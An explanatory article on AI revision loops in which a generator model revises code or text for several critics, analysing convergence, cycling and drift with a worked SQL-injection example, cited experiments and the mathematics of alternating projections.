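# Convergence, cycling and drift when an AI model revises its work for several critics

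## One generator and several critics

In a revision loop with several critics, one AI model writes a piece of code or text, and other models or programs, the critics, each judge it by their own standard, such as security, correctness or style. The first model then revises the piece to address their objections. This repeats until no critic has a serious objection or something else stops the process. The best-documented examples come from software, where teams have long had someone other than the author review a change before adding it to the shared code.

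The *generator* is the model that writes and revises the draft. A *critic* is anything that judges a draft by one standard and returns requests for changes. It can be a model or an ordinary program. In each *round*, every critic judges the draft and the generator revises it.

*MACGen* (2026), a system for writing secure programs, uses close to the simplest form of the loop. The generator writes a program from a plan and a list of security guidelines. A reviewer checks separately whether the program does its job and whether it follows the guidelines, then reports any problems it finds to the generator, which revises the program. This repeats until the program passes both checks or the system reaches its maximum number of iterations.

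In MACGen, a single reviewer applies both standards. Separate critics can run in parallel or in sequence. *Code Broker* (2026), a system that assesses code quality, runs its correctness and style assessors in parallel and merges their results when both finish. This saves time, but neither assessor can take the other's requests into account. *Adversarial Review* (2026) runs its critics in sequence. A reviewer examines the code, a second model examines the reviewer's report, and the instructions forbid any edit until the two have reached a consistent review. A builder can also let the generator revise after each critic, so that the style critic, for example, judges a draft already revised in response to the security critic.

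### A small change under review

Take a shop that wants a function to look up a customer's orders by surname. The generator's first draft, in the programming language Python, builds a database query by pasting the surname into it:

```python
def find_orders(db, surname):
    query = "SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Three critics judge this draft in parallel. The security critic, a language model, reports that a visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name will get every customer's orders, because the database will treat the extra text as part of the command. This is SQL injection, an old and common attack on websites. The correctness critic is a set of tests, one of which fails because the apostrophe in O'Brien ends the name too early and the query crashes. The style critic is a linter, a program that checks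 source code against fixed rules. It reports that the function lacks the one-line description the shop's rules require.

Each of these complaints is a *finding*. All three are *blocking*, which means that the shop will not accept the draft while they stand.

The generator adds the description and closes the security hole in the most obvious way, with a check that refuses any surname containing anything but letters. This removes the security finding and the style finding. O'Brien still cannot see his orders, though. Before, the query crashed on him; now the new check turns him away. So the generator tries again. It drops the check and puts a placeholder in the query, which sends the surname to the database separately from the command, so that nothing a visitor types can act as a command. That settles both security and correctness. Unfortunately the new version crams the whole operation into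 one line of 94 characters, and the linter allows 79, the limit in Python's standard style guide. The fourth draft splits the line in two:

```python
def find_orders(db, surname):
    """Return the id and total of each order under this surname."""
    query = "SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE surname = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (surname,)).fetchall()
```

| Draft | Security critic | Correctness critic | Style critic |
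|---|---|---|---|
| 1: surname pasted into the query | blocks (injection) | blocks (O'Brien crashes) | blocks (no description) |
| 2: letters only | passes | blocks (O'Brien refused) | passes |
| 3: placeholder, one long line | passes | passes | blocks (94 characters) |
| 4: placeholder, two lines | passes | passes | passes |

A critic's *acceptance set* is the set of all drafts to which it has no blocking objection. The security critic's acceptance set includes drafts 2, 3 and 4, the tests' set includes drafts 3 and 4, and the linter's set includes drafts 2 and 4. These are *compatible critics* because their acceptance sets share at least one draft, draft 4. The generator still needed three revisions to reach it, because its security fix left the tests failing and its fix for the tests broke a style rule.

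Suppose the security critic instead enforces a company rule that every input field must reject punctuation, while the tests still require that O'Brien can get his orders. No function can satisfy both, however capable the generator is.

The size of the acceptance set depends a good deal on which findings people treat as blocking. If the shop had treated style as advice, the loop would have ended at draft 3. *Code Review*, the documentation for the AI company Anthropic's reviewing service, defines "Important" as a bug that the author should fix before the change goes in and "Nit" as a minor issue that is worth fixing but does not block. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare grades findings as critical, warning or suggestion, and a single critical finding is enough to block a change while a lone warning is not. About one finding in twenty was critical, according to the table in Cloudflare's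 *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), so most of what these critics produce is advice.

A critic's instructions also move the boundary. Cloudflare tells its security reviewer to flag only what is "exploitable or concretely dangerous", and not to suggest extra defences where the main one is adequate. A critic with those instructions would probably let the letters-only check pass. One that insisted on placeholders would have blocked draft 2. The stricter critic might well have saved time, because its demand and O'Brien's test required the same repair.

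### Running the code and reading it

The tests and the linter produce their verdicts by running code, and unless a test is unreliable, they give the same verdict on the same draft every time. Their findings also come with evidence, such as the input tested, the result or the line at fault. Security scanners such as CodeQL and Bandit, which search source code for patterns known to be dangerous, work the same way. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving AI-written code, cites an experiment by Surikov in which feeding these two scanners' findings back to the generator increased the reduction in findings from 42% to 57%. However, a program can contain none of the patterns a scanner looks for and still be insecure.

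A language model that reads the draft gives an opinion, which can cover things no one has written a test for, such as whether a name misleads, whether an error message would confuse a customer, or whether a design makes sense. But the opinion can change when the draft has not. *ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which thirteen models judged coherence. Rewording the question without altering its meaning flipped between 8.5% and 61.3% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Strictly speaking, such a critic has either no acceptance set or one with a blurred edge, so a draft near the edge may pass in one round and fail in the next.

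In ExecuGraph, six agents produce a program together. One agent reads the code and lists possible failures, but its list is only advice. The system accepts a program if and only if the program passes when the system runs it. Deekshith and colleagues adopted this rule partly because, early in development, a reviewer that was confident but wrong had blocked correct code. However, on their own set of 30 programming problems, using small models, the full system's results did not differ detectably from those of a single attempt by a single model.

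Running the code is also less reliable than it sounds, because it depends on someone thinking of the right tests, as someone did with O'Brien. When ExecuGraph has no prepared tests for a problem, it has a language model write some, so the result still depends on a model's judgment. If that produces no usable tests, the only remaining check is whether the program runs without an error.

### From one model to a team of reviewers

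The idea goes back to a setup with no separate critics. In *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one language model wrote an answer, criticised it, and rewrote it in light of the criticism. Only the prompt, the text given to the model as instructions, changed between steps. Earlier drafts and criticisms stayed in the prompt so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. The process stopped when the task's criterion was met or after four iterations.

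Across seven tasks and three models of the time, this raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. Most of the benefit came early. When the task was to make programs faster, the average score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after the first revision, then to 27.9 after the second and 28.8 after the third.

Mathematics was the exception, with almost no gain, because the model could not find its own errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. When an outside source could tell the model whether its answer was wrong, the improvement rose to more than five points, which is a fairly direct argument for getting criticism from another source. Madaan and colleagues also noticed that on tasks with several criteria, a revision could improve a draft on one and make it worse on another, so they had the model score each quality separately and used the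 scores to choose among the drafts.

By 2026 the usual critic in software is an agent, a model that can open files and use tools on its own, and several agents examine the same change in parallel. Copilot, the AI assistant of the code-hosting site GitHub, already accounted for more than one in five code reviews there by March, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. In October, Balanced became Copilot's default review level, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review* (2026). Pogorelec's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that Balanced uses three reviewers and a fourth that checks their findings, while the most thorough level uses eight reviewers running on three different models.

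GitHub argues for using several critics because different models miss different bugs. In its test on 219 proposed changes, with a budget of $3 per review, two models together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, while the best arrangement with one model caught 61.3%. Cloudflare instead divides the work among up to seven specialists, which cover subjects such as security, performance, code quality and documentation. A coordinating model then merges their findings into one comment. Anthropic's service also gives each agent a different class of problem to look for, then checks the candidate findings against how the code behaves. These specialists are more like the three critics in the shop example than GitHub's critics are, and they are more likely to call for conflicting changes to a draft.

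Either a person or an AI agent may do the revising. At Cloudflare, the engineer who proposed a change revises it, with or without AI help. Over 30 days in March and April 2026, the average proposal there went through 2.7 reviews, counting the first review and the repeats after each set of fixes. No person is needed in the loop when an agent both writes the code and acts on the findings. GitHub (2026) has offered part of this loop since August, with automatic Copilot reviews of changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent.

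Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. The survey was run by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. This figure should be treated with some caution because the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review. Many of these organisations may also check the code by hand, since 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it goes into the codebase. Only 14% said their organisations have clear, consistently applied standards for these reviews.

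### Three choices for the builder

Whoever sets up a loop like this has to choose how many rounds to allow, how to combine the critics' verdicts, and when to hand the case to someone else. These choices differ considerably between current systems.

To limit rounds, Anthropic suggests telling the reviewer to raise only Important findings after its first review, which keeps a one-line fix from "reaching round seven on style alone". To combine verdicts, GitHub's cheapest level counts votes, so a bug that only one of its four reviewers spots may never reach the author. Cloudflare's coordinator throws out findings it considers speculative and leans towards approval. By contrast, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that any open finding blocks the change on the team that builds Anthropic's coding agent.

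Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system that leaves every approval to a human. Cloudflare lets its system approve or block proposed changes by itself, but a human reviewer can force an approval by writing "break glass" in a comment. Engineers did this on 0.6% of proposed changes.

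## Convergence, cycling and drift told apart

Whether another round is worthwhile depends on whether the loop is converging, cycling or drifting. The shop's loop ended at draft 4 because every critic accepted that draft. Other loops end only because someone stops them, and an observer may not be able to tell whether one more revision would have succeeded or the loop would have gone on forever.

Convergence, cycling and drift are easier to tell apart if we treat a whole round as one operation, F, that turns each draft into the next. Starting from a draft *d*, the later drafts are F(*d*), F(F(*d*)), and so on. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, describes agents' loops in the same way. Such a loop is a dynamical system, meaning something that changes by applying the same rule repeatedly.

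### What a loop can do

A *fixed point* is a draft that another round leaves unchanged, so that F(*d*) = *d*. It is an *approved fixed point* if no critic has a blocking objection to it. When people talk about a loop converging, they usually hope for an approved fixed point.

A loop is at a *standstill* when a blocking finding remains and the revisions do nothing about it. In the simplest case, the generator returns exactly the same draft, a fixed point that nobody has approved. The generator can also change the draft without fixing the fault, for example by rewording a comment or renaming a variable.

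A *limit cycle* could arise in the shop example if the generator hasn't tried the placeholder. Its letters-only check satisfies the security critic, but the tests fail because O'Brien can't get his orders. The generator then drops the check and instead doubles every apostrophe before pasting the name into the query. O'Brien can now get his orders, but the security critic blocks the draft because home-made protection of this kind is easy to get wrong. The generator goes back to the letters-only check, and the tests fail again. It could alternate between these two versions forever, even though the placeholder version would satisfy every critic.

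*Drift* is change that accumulates without repeating and leads away from the task. Suppose the generator responds to each objection by adding a feature, first a search for similar spellings, then a store of recent results, then a limit on how many orders to return. Each addition looks reasonable compared with the previous draft, but after eight of them the function may no longer reliably return a customer's orders.

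| Behaviour | Sign in the loop's records |
|---|---|
| Fixed point | The new draft is identical to the last one |
| Approved fixed point | The draft has stopped changing and no blocking finding remains |
| Standstill | The same blocking finding returns, and the code at fault has hardly changed |
| Limit cycle | The draft matches one from two or more rounds ago, but not the last one |
| Drift | The draft moves further and further from the task, and no earlier draft returns |

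Checking for these signs requires measuring how different two drafts are, commonly with the *normalised edit distance*. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Identical texts score 0, and texts with no characters in common score 1.

Comparing each draft only with the previous one will miss drift, because small changes can add up. Tacheny therefore measured how similar in meaning each version was to both the previous version and the original. He had a small model rewrite a sentence about music 50 times. When the model was told to make the sentence more fluent, each version stayed close to the previous one (0.82 to 0.95, where 1 means the same), and similarity to the original levelled off at about 0.75. When it was told to summarise the sentence and then negate it, similarity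 to the original was mostly below 0.2. Neither run produced a cycle. The test used only one sentence and one model, so it illustrates the measurements more than it establishes anything about models in general.

The first draft is also an imperfect stand-in for the task. The shop's first draft was insecure, so a good loop should move away from it. Recognising drift in code requires tests of what the code is supposed to do.

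### Why a simple loop must stop or repeat

A revision loop must eventually reach a fixed point or enter a limit cycle if drafts have a maximum length, the same draft always leads to the same next draft, and no model in the loop stores information from earlier rounds.

The proof relies on the fact that only a finite number of texts, N, fit within the maximum length. After N rounds the loop has produced N + 1 drafts, counting the first, so at least two must be identical. Suppose the draft after round 5 is the same as the draft after round 3. The same draft always leads to the same next one, so round 6 must repeat round 4, round 7 must repeat round 5, and so on forever, in a cycle of length two. If the two identical drafts are consecutive, the cycle has length one, which is a fixed point.

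Under these conditions, drift can't last forever, but N is so large that a loop could drift for longer than the universe has existed without contradicting the proof. The shop's finished function is roughly 200 characters long, and an alphabet of 100 characters gives 10^400 possible texts of that length.

If such a loop produces an exact copy of a rejected draft even once, it will never reach an approved one, however many more rounds the builder runs.

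In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), several models repeatedly rephrased a sentence, seeing only the latest version and always choosing the most probable next word. They typically reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few steps. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

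### When chance enters

Most systems draw each word at random, with more probable words drawn more often. A setting called the temperature controls how often improbable words appear. A critic that is a language model adds more randomness. F then gives a probability for every possible next draft instead of a single next draft. If those probabilities depend only on the current draft, the loop is a *Markov chain*.

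A repeated draft is now much weaker evidence that the loop will never succeed. Suppose that in the shop's cycle, the generator has a one in ten chance of producing the placeholder each time it revises the letters-only draft. Otherwise it doubles the apostrophes, and the next revision always returns to the letters-only draft. Let *a* be the average number of revisions needed to reach the placeholder from the letters-only draft, and *b* the average number from the doubled-apostrophe draft. Then *a* = 1 + 0.9*b* and *b* = 1 + *a*, which gives *a* = 19. The loop is certain to succeed eventually, but a builder who starts from the letters-only draft and allows four revisions has an 81% chance of seeing only the cycle.

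*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) applies the same kind of calculation to a loop between a language model and a program that verifies the model's work, using a matrix form that handles any number of states.

When revisions are partly random, the loop never ends once it enters a group of drafts that it can't leave and that contains no approved draft. If every draft can lead to an approved one through some series of revisions, however unlikely each step is, the loop is certain to reach an approved draft eventually.

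Plain sampling gives every possible word some chance of coming next, so any draft could in principle follow any other. The loop will therefore eventually find a draft in all the critics' acceptance sets if one exists, and will never end if none does. But finding it could take a trillion rounds, and many systems rule out the least likely words, which can put some drafts out of reach. A builder needs to know how likely approval is within the number of rounds they can run, and the theory doesn't provide that probability.

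Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase 450 sentences in chains of 500 rounds each, this time with random sampling. The chains repeated themselves often, producing on average between 104 and 163 different sentences, depending on the source of the text. Yet at least 66% of the chains from each source were still producing some new sentence in the last 50 rounds, and no more than about 11% had narrowed to three or fewer. When the model rephrased whole paragraphs, exact repeats were uncommon within 50 rounds, although individual sentences often came back. A program is usually longer than a paragraph, so someone watching for cycles in code should probably compare functions or findings rather than wait for the whole draft to recur.

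An unchanged draft is also weaker evidence of convergence than it seems. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 improve 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts came back unchanged in at least one round, but only 56% did in the last round. At temperature 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness, all 50 came back unchanged at some point, yet four still changed in the final round. A deterministic loop could not change a draft it had already returned unchanged, so setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee the conditions of the finite-state proof.

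For this reason Wu and colleagues also used a looser standard. They counted a text as settled if its edit distance from the previous version was below 0.02 and its word count changed by less than 3%, twice in a row. Every abstract met that standard at both temperatures, on average within the first three rounds.

### What a growing history changes

Both arguments assume that the next draft depends only on the current one, but many generators take more than the current draft as input. SELF-REFINE kept earlier drafts and criticisms in the prompt, and a coding agent's context may contain the whole conversation, including old test results.

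If the system keeps the whole conversation, the same draft can lead to different revisions in round 3 and round 5, because the conversation is longer by round 5. The finite-state proof requires the draft and the history to repeat together. A history that grows every round never repeats, so a returning draft doesn't prove that the loop is stuck. The proof does work if the system keeps only the last few rounds and we count those rounds as part of the state.

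One can check whether a particular system behaves as if it had no memory. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits Markov chains to the records of AI agents and includes statistical tests to detect when the records don't support the model.

A generator that can see its failed attempts can avoid repeating them. Keeping this history seems to have helped *A-ProS* (2026), a system that repairs programs using feedback from several models. With a pairing of GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the system solved 40.4% of problems by the third revision when it kept the conversation, and 29.8% when it cleared the conversation before each attempt. It also repeated the same kinds of error less often when it kept the conversation.

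Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They had 19 models revise texts to meet requirements such as an exact word count or a list of words to include. After each attempt, a program listed exactly which requirements the text still violated, and the model could revise up to eight times. Failed runs often repeated an earlier text character for character, even though the conversation still contained the earlier attempts. Runs that had repeated a text were much less likely to recover later. Removing the earlier conversation changed how often models escaped from a repeat, but it didn't reliably improve their final success.

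I don't think these two experiments contradict each other. A failed program may contain new information about the problem, but a paragraph that is six words too long adds little to the latest feedback.

The same experiment produced clear standstills. Qwen3 30B-A3B was asked for changes ranging from cutting ten words to adding twenty, but its median change in length was zero. The feedback was always correct, so the failure came from the generator. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, while the weakest model did so in 17.4%. On tasks this small, getting stuck is mainly a problem for builders who use cheaper models.

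A longer history does not always make drift worse. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far several models' next-word predictions departed from GPT-4.1's in the same conversation. In one task, the model had to write three bullet points in a formal tone while the user kept pressing for a chattier one. Over eight turns, the gap fluctuated around a steady level. Reminding the models of the goal lowered that level, for example from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. But a loop that levels off far from its task has still failed, and GPT-4.1's behaviour is only a rough guide to what the task requires.

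Conversations can settle into a pattern without repeating any text. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate 20 controversial topics. Models paired with copies of themselves settled into patterns that depended on the model, not the topic, and in mixed pairs some models shifted their partners towards their own patterns. A critic might influence a generator in the same way, though these models were debating, not revising a draft.

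### Cycling without any critics

A model's rewriting can cycle even without critics, so a cycle alone doesn't show that critics want incompatible things. The best evidence comes from *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Four of the models did the same with 400 Chinese sentences. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one was used in the next round.

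When Wang and colleagues calculated the normalised edit distance between every pair of rounds, they found that the even-numbered versions resembled each other and so did the odd-numbered ones. The models had fallen into a two-step cycle rather than wandering through the many paraphrases that even a short sentence has. In one example, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

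The score for cycle strength is 1 minus the average distance between versions two rounds apart. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86, while Llama3-70B had a weaker cycle at 0.60. A text that had stopped changing would score 1, so a high score indicates a cycle only if the text also alternates between odd and even rounds.

They then tried to break it, mostly using paragraphs:

- Choosing at random among four different prompts in each round left the cycle in place.
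- So did alternating among four different models.
- A higher temperature made successive versions differ more, but the cycle survived until the text turned into nonsense.
- A more elaborate prompt, which demanded variety in grammar, reduced the score from 0.80 to 0.67.
- Replacing some words with synonyms, so that 5% of the text changed each round, barely mattered (0.77 to 0.73). Swapping words around did more (0.62).

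Showing the model its previous paraphrase as well as the current one lengthened the cycle to three steps but did not end it. This makes sense because the new version had to differ from the last two, and the one before those was the nearest familiar option.

Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and the models' confidence increases in both directions over successive rounds. They found similar behaviour when the models polished or clarified text, or translated it back and forth.

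The instruction probably matters as well. A model asked for a paraphrase has to change the text every time, so it can't stop. Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to leave a sentence alone if it was already as good as it could be, and their abstracts settled with no sign of lasting oscillation. The models also differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the instruction.

However, a comparison within a single model supports the same conclusion. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, had GPT-5.1 rework 230 pieces of Java code five times. When they asked only for better readability, the share of lines left unchanged rose from 45% in the first round to 92% in the fifth. When they asked for meaningful names, the model still renamed things in about a fifth of the lines in later rounds. When they asked for better comments, some of the code showed signs of a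 two-step cycle, with versions two rounds apart more alike than neighbouring ones.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, ran much longer chains, in which a model altered a small program 300 times. In one chain, the model spent most of the run switching between two programs. Asking for "exploratory modifications" instead of "minor but meaningful modifications" raised the average number of different programs from 52 to 269. The choice of model mattered just as much, with totals ranging from 6 to 301. The programs were in a tiny language made for the purpose, so these numbers may not carry over to ordinary code.

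A single critic that always asks for some change could make a review loop cycle, because its requests have the same effect as an instruction to paraphrase. A cycle therefore doesn't prove that the critics disagree.

### A review that ran out of rounds

Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* (July 2026) describes a real review loop that failed. The company, which sells security software, had an agent build a feature for changing the email address on a user's account. The user had to enter a password and then confirm the change through a message sent to the old address. The agent built this correctly, but it left in place an older route for updating accounts. That route accepted a new email address without confirmation, so anyone using it could bypass the new protection.

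In the first round, the security reviewer reported the bypass, the only blocking finding. The generator then made the old route refuse any request that contained an email address. But other parts of the application sent back the whole user record, including the email, with every update, so those requests now failed. In the second round, the generator fixed that, but the bypass was open again. Four reviewers now reported it, and there were seven blocking findings. The third round didn't resolve it either. The loop reached its limit and stopped after about half an hour, with 37 findings outstanding, seven of them blocking.

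The reviewers agreed that the bypass was real, but they described the repair differently. One wanted the application to "reject" such requests, another to "strip" the email address from them, and a third to "ignore" it. Rejecting returns an error, while stripping and ignoring both let the rest of the update through and would look much the same to a user. Contrast Security blames both these differences in wording and the repair's need for two separate parts of the program to work together.

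The reviewers' wording explains the later rounds better than the first. In the first round there was only one blocking finding, and the generator still chose a repair that broke something else. Contrast Security doesn't report a second run in which the reviewers used the same word, so nobody knows whether that would have helped.

The first two rounds look more like the start of a cycle than drift, because the bypass was open, then closed in a way that broke other requests, then open again. The third round left it open, which looks like a standstill. The rise from one blocking finding to seven looks like drift, but it exaggerates how much worse the code became, because several reviewers were now reporting the same hole. The loop also stayed on its task and was still working on the email change when it stopped.

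The run is best read as one turn of a cycle followed by a standstill, with the fault returning even if the exact text did not. Three rounds are too few to be sure. The published account gives the number of findings but not the drafts, so outsiders can't measure how far apart the drafts are. It also covers only one run, chosen because it went wrong, and Contrast Security says that most of its runs converge. If the loop had continued, another swing between an open bypass and broken requests would have pointed to a cycle, while the same open bypass in every later round would have confirmed the standstill.

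## Critics that one draft can satisfy

Critics can pull a draft back and forth, as in the Contrast Security run, even when one draft could satisfy them all. The loop may still settle on such a draft. The mathematics of *alternating projections* gives conditions under which it must settle and a formula for how long that takes.

The method is to make the smallest edit that satisfies one critic, then the smallest edit that satisfies the next, and repeat. A move from a point to the nearest point of a set is called a *projection*, and each edit projects the draft onto one critic's acceptance set. *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (Censor and Zaknoon, 2018) explains that such methods suit problems where it is easier to reach each set separately than to reach a point in all of them. A generator with several specialist critics often faces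 this kind of problem.

### One critic at a time

A leaflet about a medicine might have one part on benefits and one on risks. A balance critic requires the two parts to be equally long, and a length critic requires exactly 100 words on risks. Only a draft with 100 words in each part satisfies both.

The first draft has 500 words on benefits and 100 on risks. The smallest edit that balances them cuts 200 words from the benefits and adds 200 to the risks, leaving 300 on each. ("Smallest" means the shortest straight line on a graph with one word count on each axis.) The length critic then cuts the risks back to 100 words. In the second round, balancing leaves 200 words on each, and the length critic again cuts the risks to 100. The third round ends with 150 on benefits and 100 on risks. The surplus on benefits halves every round, from 400 to 200 to 100 to 50.

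On the graph, each critic's acceptance set is a straight line. Lines and planes through the origin, and their counterparts in more dimensions, are called subspaces. A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so "at most 300 words" is convex and "either 100 or 300 words" is not. Ginat (2018), in *The Method of Alternating Projections*, traces the main theorems:

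| Theorem | Acceptance sets | Where the drafts settle |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1949 | Two subspaces | The common point nearest the start |
| Halperin, 1962 | Any finite number of subspaces, in a repeating order | The common point nearest the start |
| Bregman, 1965 | Convex sets with a common point, in a repeating order | Some common point, which may not be the nearest |

The sets must also be closed, meaning they include their edges. The lines don't have to pass through the origin, because shifting everything together doesn't affect convergence. If finitely many numbers describe a draft, the subspace results hold for any order of critics, as long as every critic keeps getting a turn. If a draft takes infinitely many numbers to describe, an irregular order can prevent convergence with as few as three subspaces, and Bregman's theorem gives only a weaker kind of convergence.

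The reason all this works is quite short. Let *c* be any draft that every critic accepts, *x* the current draft, and *p* the nearest point to *x* in one critic's set. That set contains both *p* and *c*, so by convexity it contains the line between them. Suppose the angle at *p* between the directions to *x* and to *c* were less than 90°. Then a small step from *p* towards *c* would get closer to *x*, and *p* wouldn't be the nearest point after all. So the angle is at least 90°, and Pythagoras gives

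|*p* − *c*|² ≤ |*x* − *c*|² − |*x* − *p*|².

Every edit therefore brings the draft closer to *c*, and larger edits reduce the distance more. This is true for every common draft, even though the generator isn't given their locations.

Compatible critics with convex acceptance sets therefore can't produce a limit cycle. For an old draft to come back, its distance from *c* would have to grow again, and it never does. Summing the inequality over all the edits also shows that their squared sizes total no more than the square of the starting distance. A loop that starts 10 units from a common draft can make at most 100 edits of one unit or more.

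### Why nearly opposed critics are slow

Eventual convergence is of little use to a builder who can run only five rounds. If two lines cross at an angle θ and a draft starts on one of them, at a distance *r* from the crossing, the first edit moves it to the nearest point on the other line, which is *r* cos θ from the crossing. The edit back to the original line leaves it *r* cos²θ away. Each full round therefore multiplies the error by cos²θ, and cutting the error to a hundredth takes ln 0.01 / ln cos²θ rounds, rounded up.

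| Angle between the lines | Error left after one round | Rounds to reach a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0% | 1 |
| 45° | 50% | 7 |
| 30° | 75% | 17 |
| 20° | 88% | 38 |
| 10° | 97% | 151 |
| 5° | 99.2% | 604 |

At small angles, halving the angle roughly quadruples the number of rounds.

The lines for the leaflet's two critics cross at 45°. Suppose a new critic replaces the length critic and requires the risks part to have 30 words plus 70% of the number in the benefits part. A leaflet with 100 words in each part is still the only one that satisfies both critics, but the lines now cross at 10°. A draft with 500 words on benefits and 380 on risks satisfies the new critic. The balance critic's edit changes it to 440 words on each, and the new critic's edit then changes it to about 488 on benefits and 372 on risks. The generator has added or deleted about 236 words, but the leaflet is only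 12 words shorter on benefits and 8 shorter on risks. After five such rounds, it still has about 443 words on benefits.

Both critics are reasonable here, and the same leaflet would satisfy both. But they ask for almost opposite changes, so each edit undoes most of the one before. Someone watching the loop could easily conclude that the critics want incompatible things.

The same formula holds for subspaces of any dimension if θ is replaced with the *Friedrichs angle*, the smallest angle between the two subspaces after leaving out the directions they share. Badea, Grivaux and Müller (2010) extended the idea to more than two subspaces in *The rate of convergence in the method of alternating projections*.

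Convergence can be much slower when curved sets only just touch. For example, a draft might start on a straight line, one radius from the point where a disc touches it. After *n* rounds, the draft's distance from that point is 1/√(*n* + 1) of a radius, so reaching a hundredth of a radius takes 9,999 rounds. If the line instead cuts a tenth of a radius into the disc, the draft gets a hundred times closer to its final position in 17 rounds. *Local linear convergence of alternating projections in metric spaces with bounded curvature* (2021) describes the condition that prevents the slow case for convex sets, which is that no flat boundary separates them. This is a reason for builders to leave some slack in each standard. "Between 90 and 110 words" gives up little compared with "exactly 100", and more drafts will satisfy every critic.

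In their Stanford lecture notes *Alternating Projections*, Boyd and Dattorro (2003) warn that the method can be slow and recommend it when each projection is easy to compute. A language model's revision takes far more computation than a projection onto a line, so most revision loops cannot run for 151 rounds.

### Storing earlier corrections

When the acceptance sets are convex but not straight lines or planes, the draft can settle further from the original than it needs to. Suppose one critic allows at most 200 words in the whole leaflet and another allows at most 100 on risks. The first draft has 120 words on benefits and 140 on risks, which is 60 over the total limit. The model first makes the smallest edit that meets that limit, cutting 30 words from each part to leave 90 on benefits and 110 on risks. It then cuts 10 more words on risks to satisfy the second critic. Both critics accept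 the resulting leaflet, with 90 words on benefits and 100 on risks, and the loop ends.

But the nearest acceptable leaflet had 100 words in each part. The generator's later cut to the risks part made room for ten words on benefits that it had already removed, and neither critic will call for restoring them.

Dykstra's algorithm, from 1983, fixes this by storing the last correction it made for each critic. When it returns to a critic, it undoes that correction, finds the nearest point the critic accepts, and stores the new correction in place of the old one. In the leaflet, the stored correction for the total was 30 words from each part. The algorithm adds these back to the current leaflet, taking it from 90 and 100 words to 120 and 130, then applies the limit on the total, which gives 95 and 105. Next, it restores the 10 words it cut for the risks critic and applies the limit of 100 again.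 The second round ends at 95 and 100, the third at 97.5 and 100, and the drafts approach 100 and 100.

*Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) explains that if any two closed convex sets share a point, the algorithm converges to the shared point nearest the start. If the sets are straight lines or planes, the stored corrections make no difference, because plain alternating projections already find the nearest point. *On Dykstra's algorithm* (2020) gives other conditions under which the two methods produce the same drafts and finish almost at once.

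Dykstra's algorithm takes more rounds than plain projections. Plain projections produced an acceptable leaflet after one round, while Dykstra's algorithm was still adjusting it in the third. A very large early correction can also take many rounds to wear off, and the drafts may alternate between the same two versions in the meantime. The stored corrections are still changing during those rounds, so the algorithm isn't stuck.

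A generator that records what each critic asked for has part of the information that Dykstra's algorithm uses. Suppose that in the shop example, the generator first responded to the injection finding by limiting surnames to 12 characters, since a short input leaves less room for an attack. This doesn't satisfy the security critic, so the generator adds the placeholder. The limit is now unnecessary, but it stays in the code because no critic objects to it, and a customer called Featherstonehaugh can't see his orders. To remove the limit, the generator needs a record that links each change to the finding behind it, because a list of the critics' requests doesn't show that the limit was a response to a finding the placeholder has since resolved.

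Dykstra's algorithm deals with one set at a time, but a capable model can also use the record to consider all the requests together and look for a single edit that meets them, as the placeholder did for the security critic and the tests. This may partly explain why A-ProS solved more problems when it kept the conversation. But that comparison didn't measure how much of the original draft survived, so it is little evidence of whether a record keeps the final draft close to the first one.

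### Do real drafts meet the conditions?

The theorems assume that the acceptance sets are convex and stay fixed, and that every edit is the smallest possible. Real loops meet these conditions to very different degrees.

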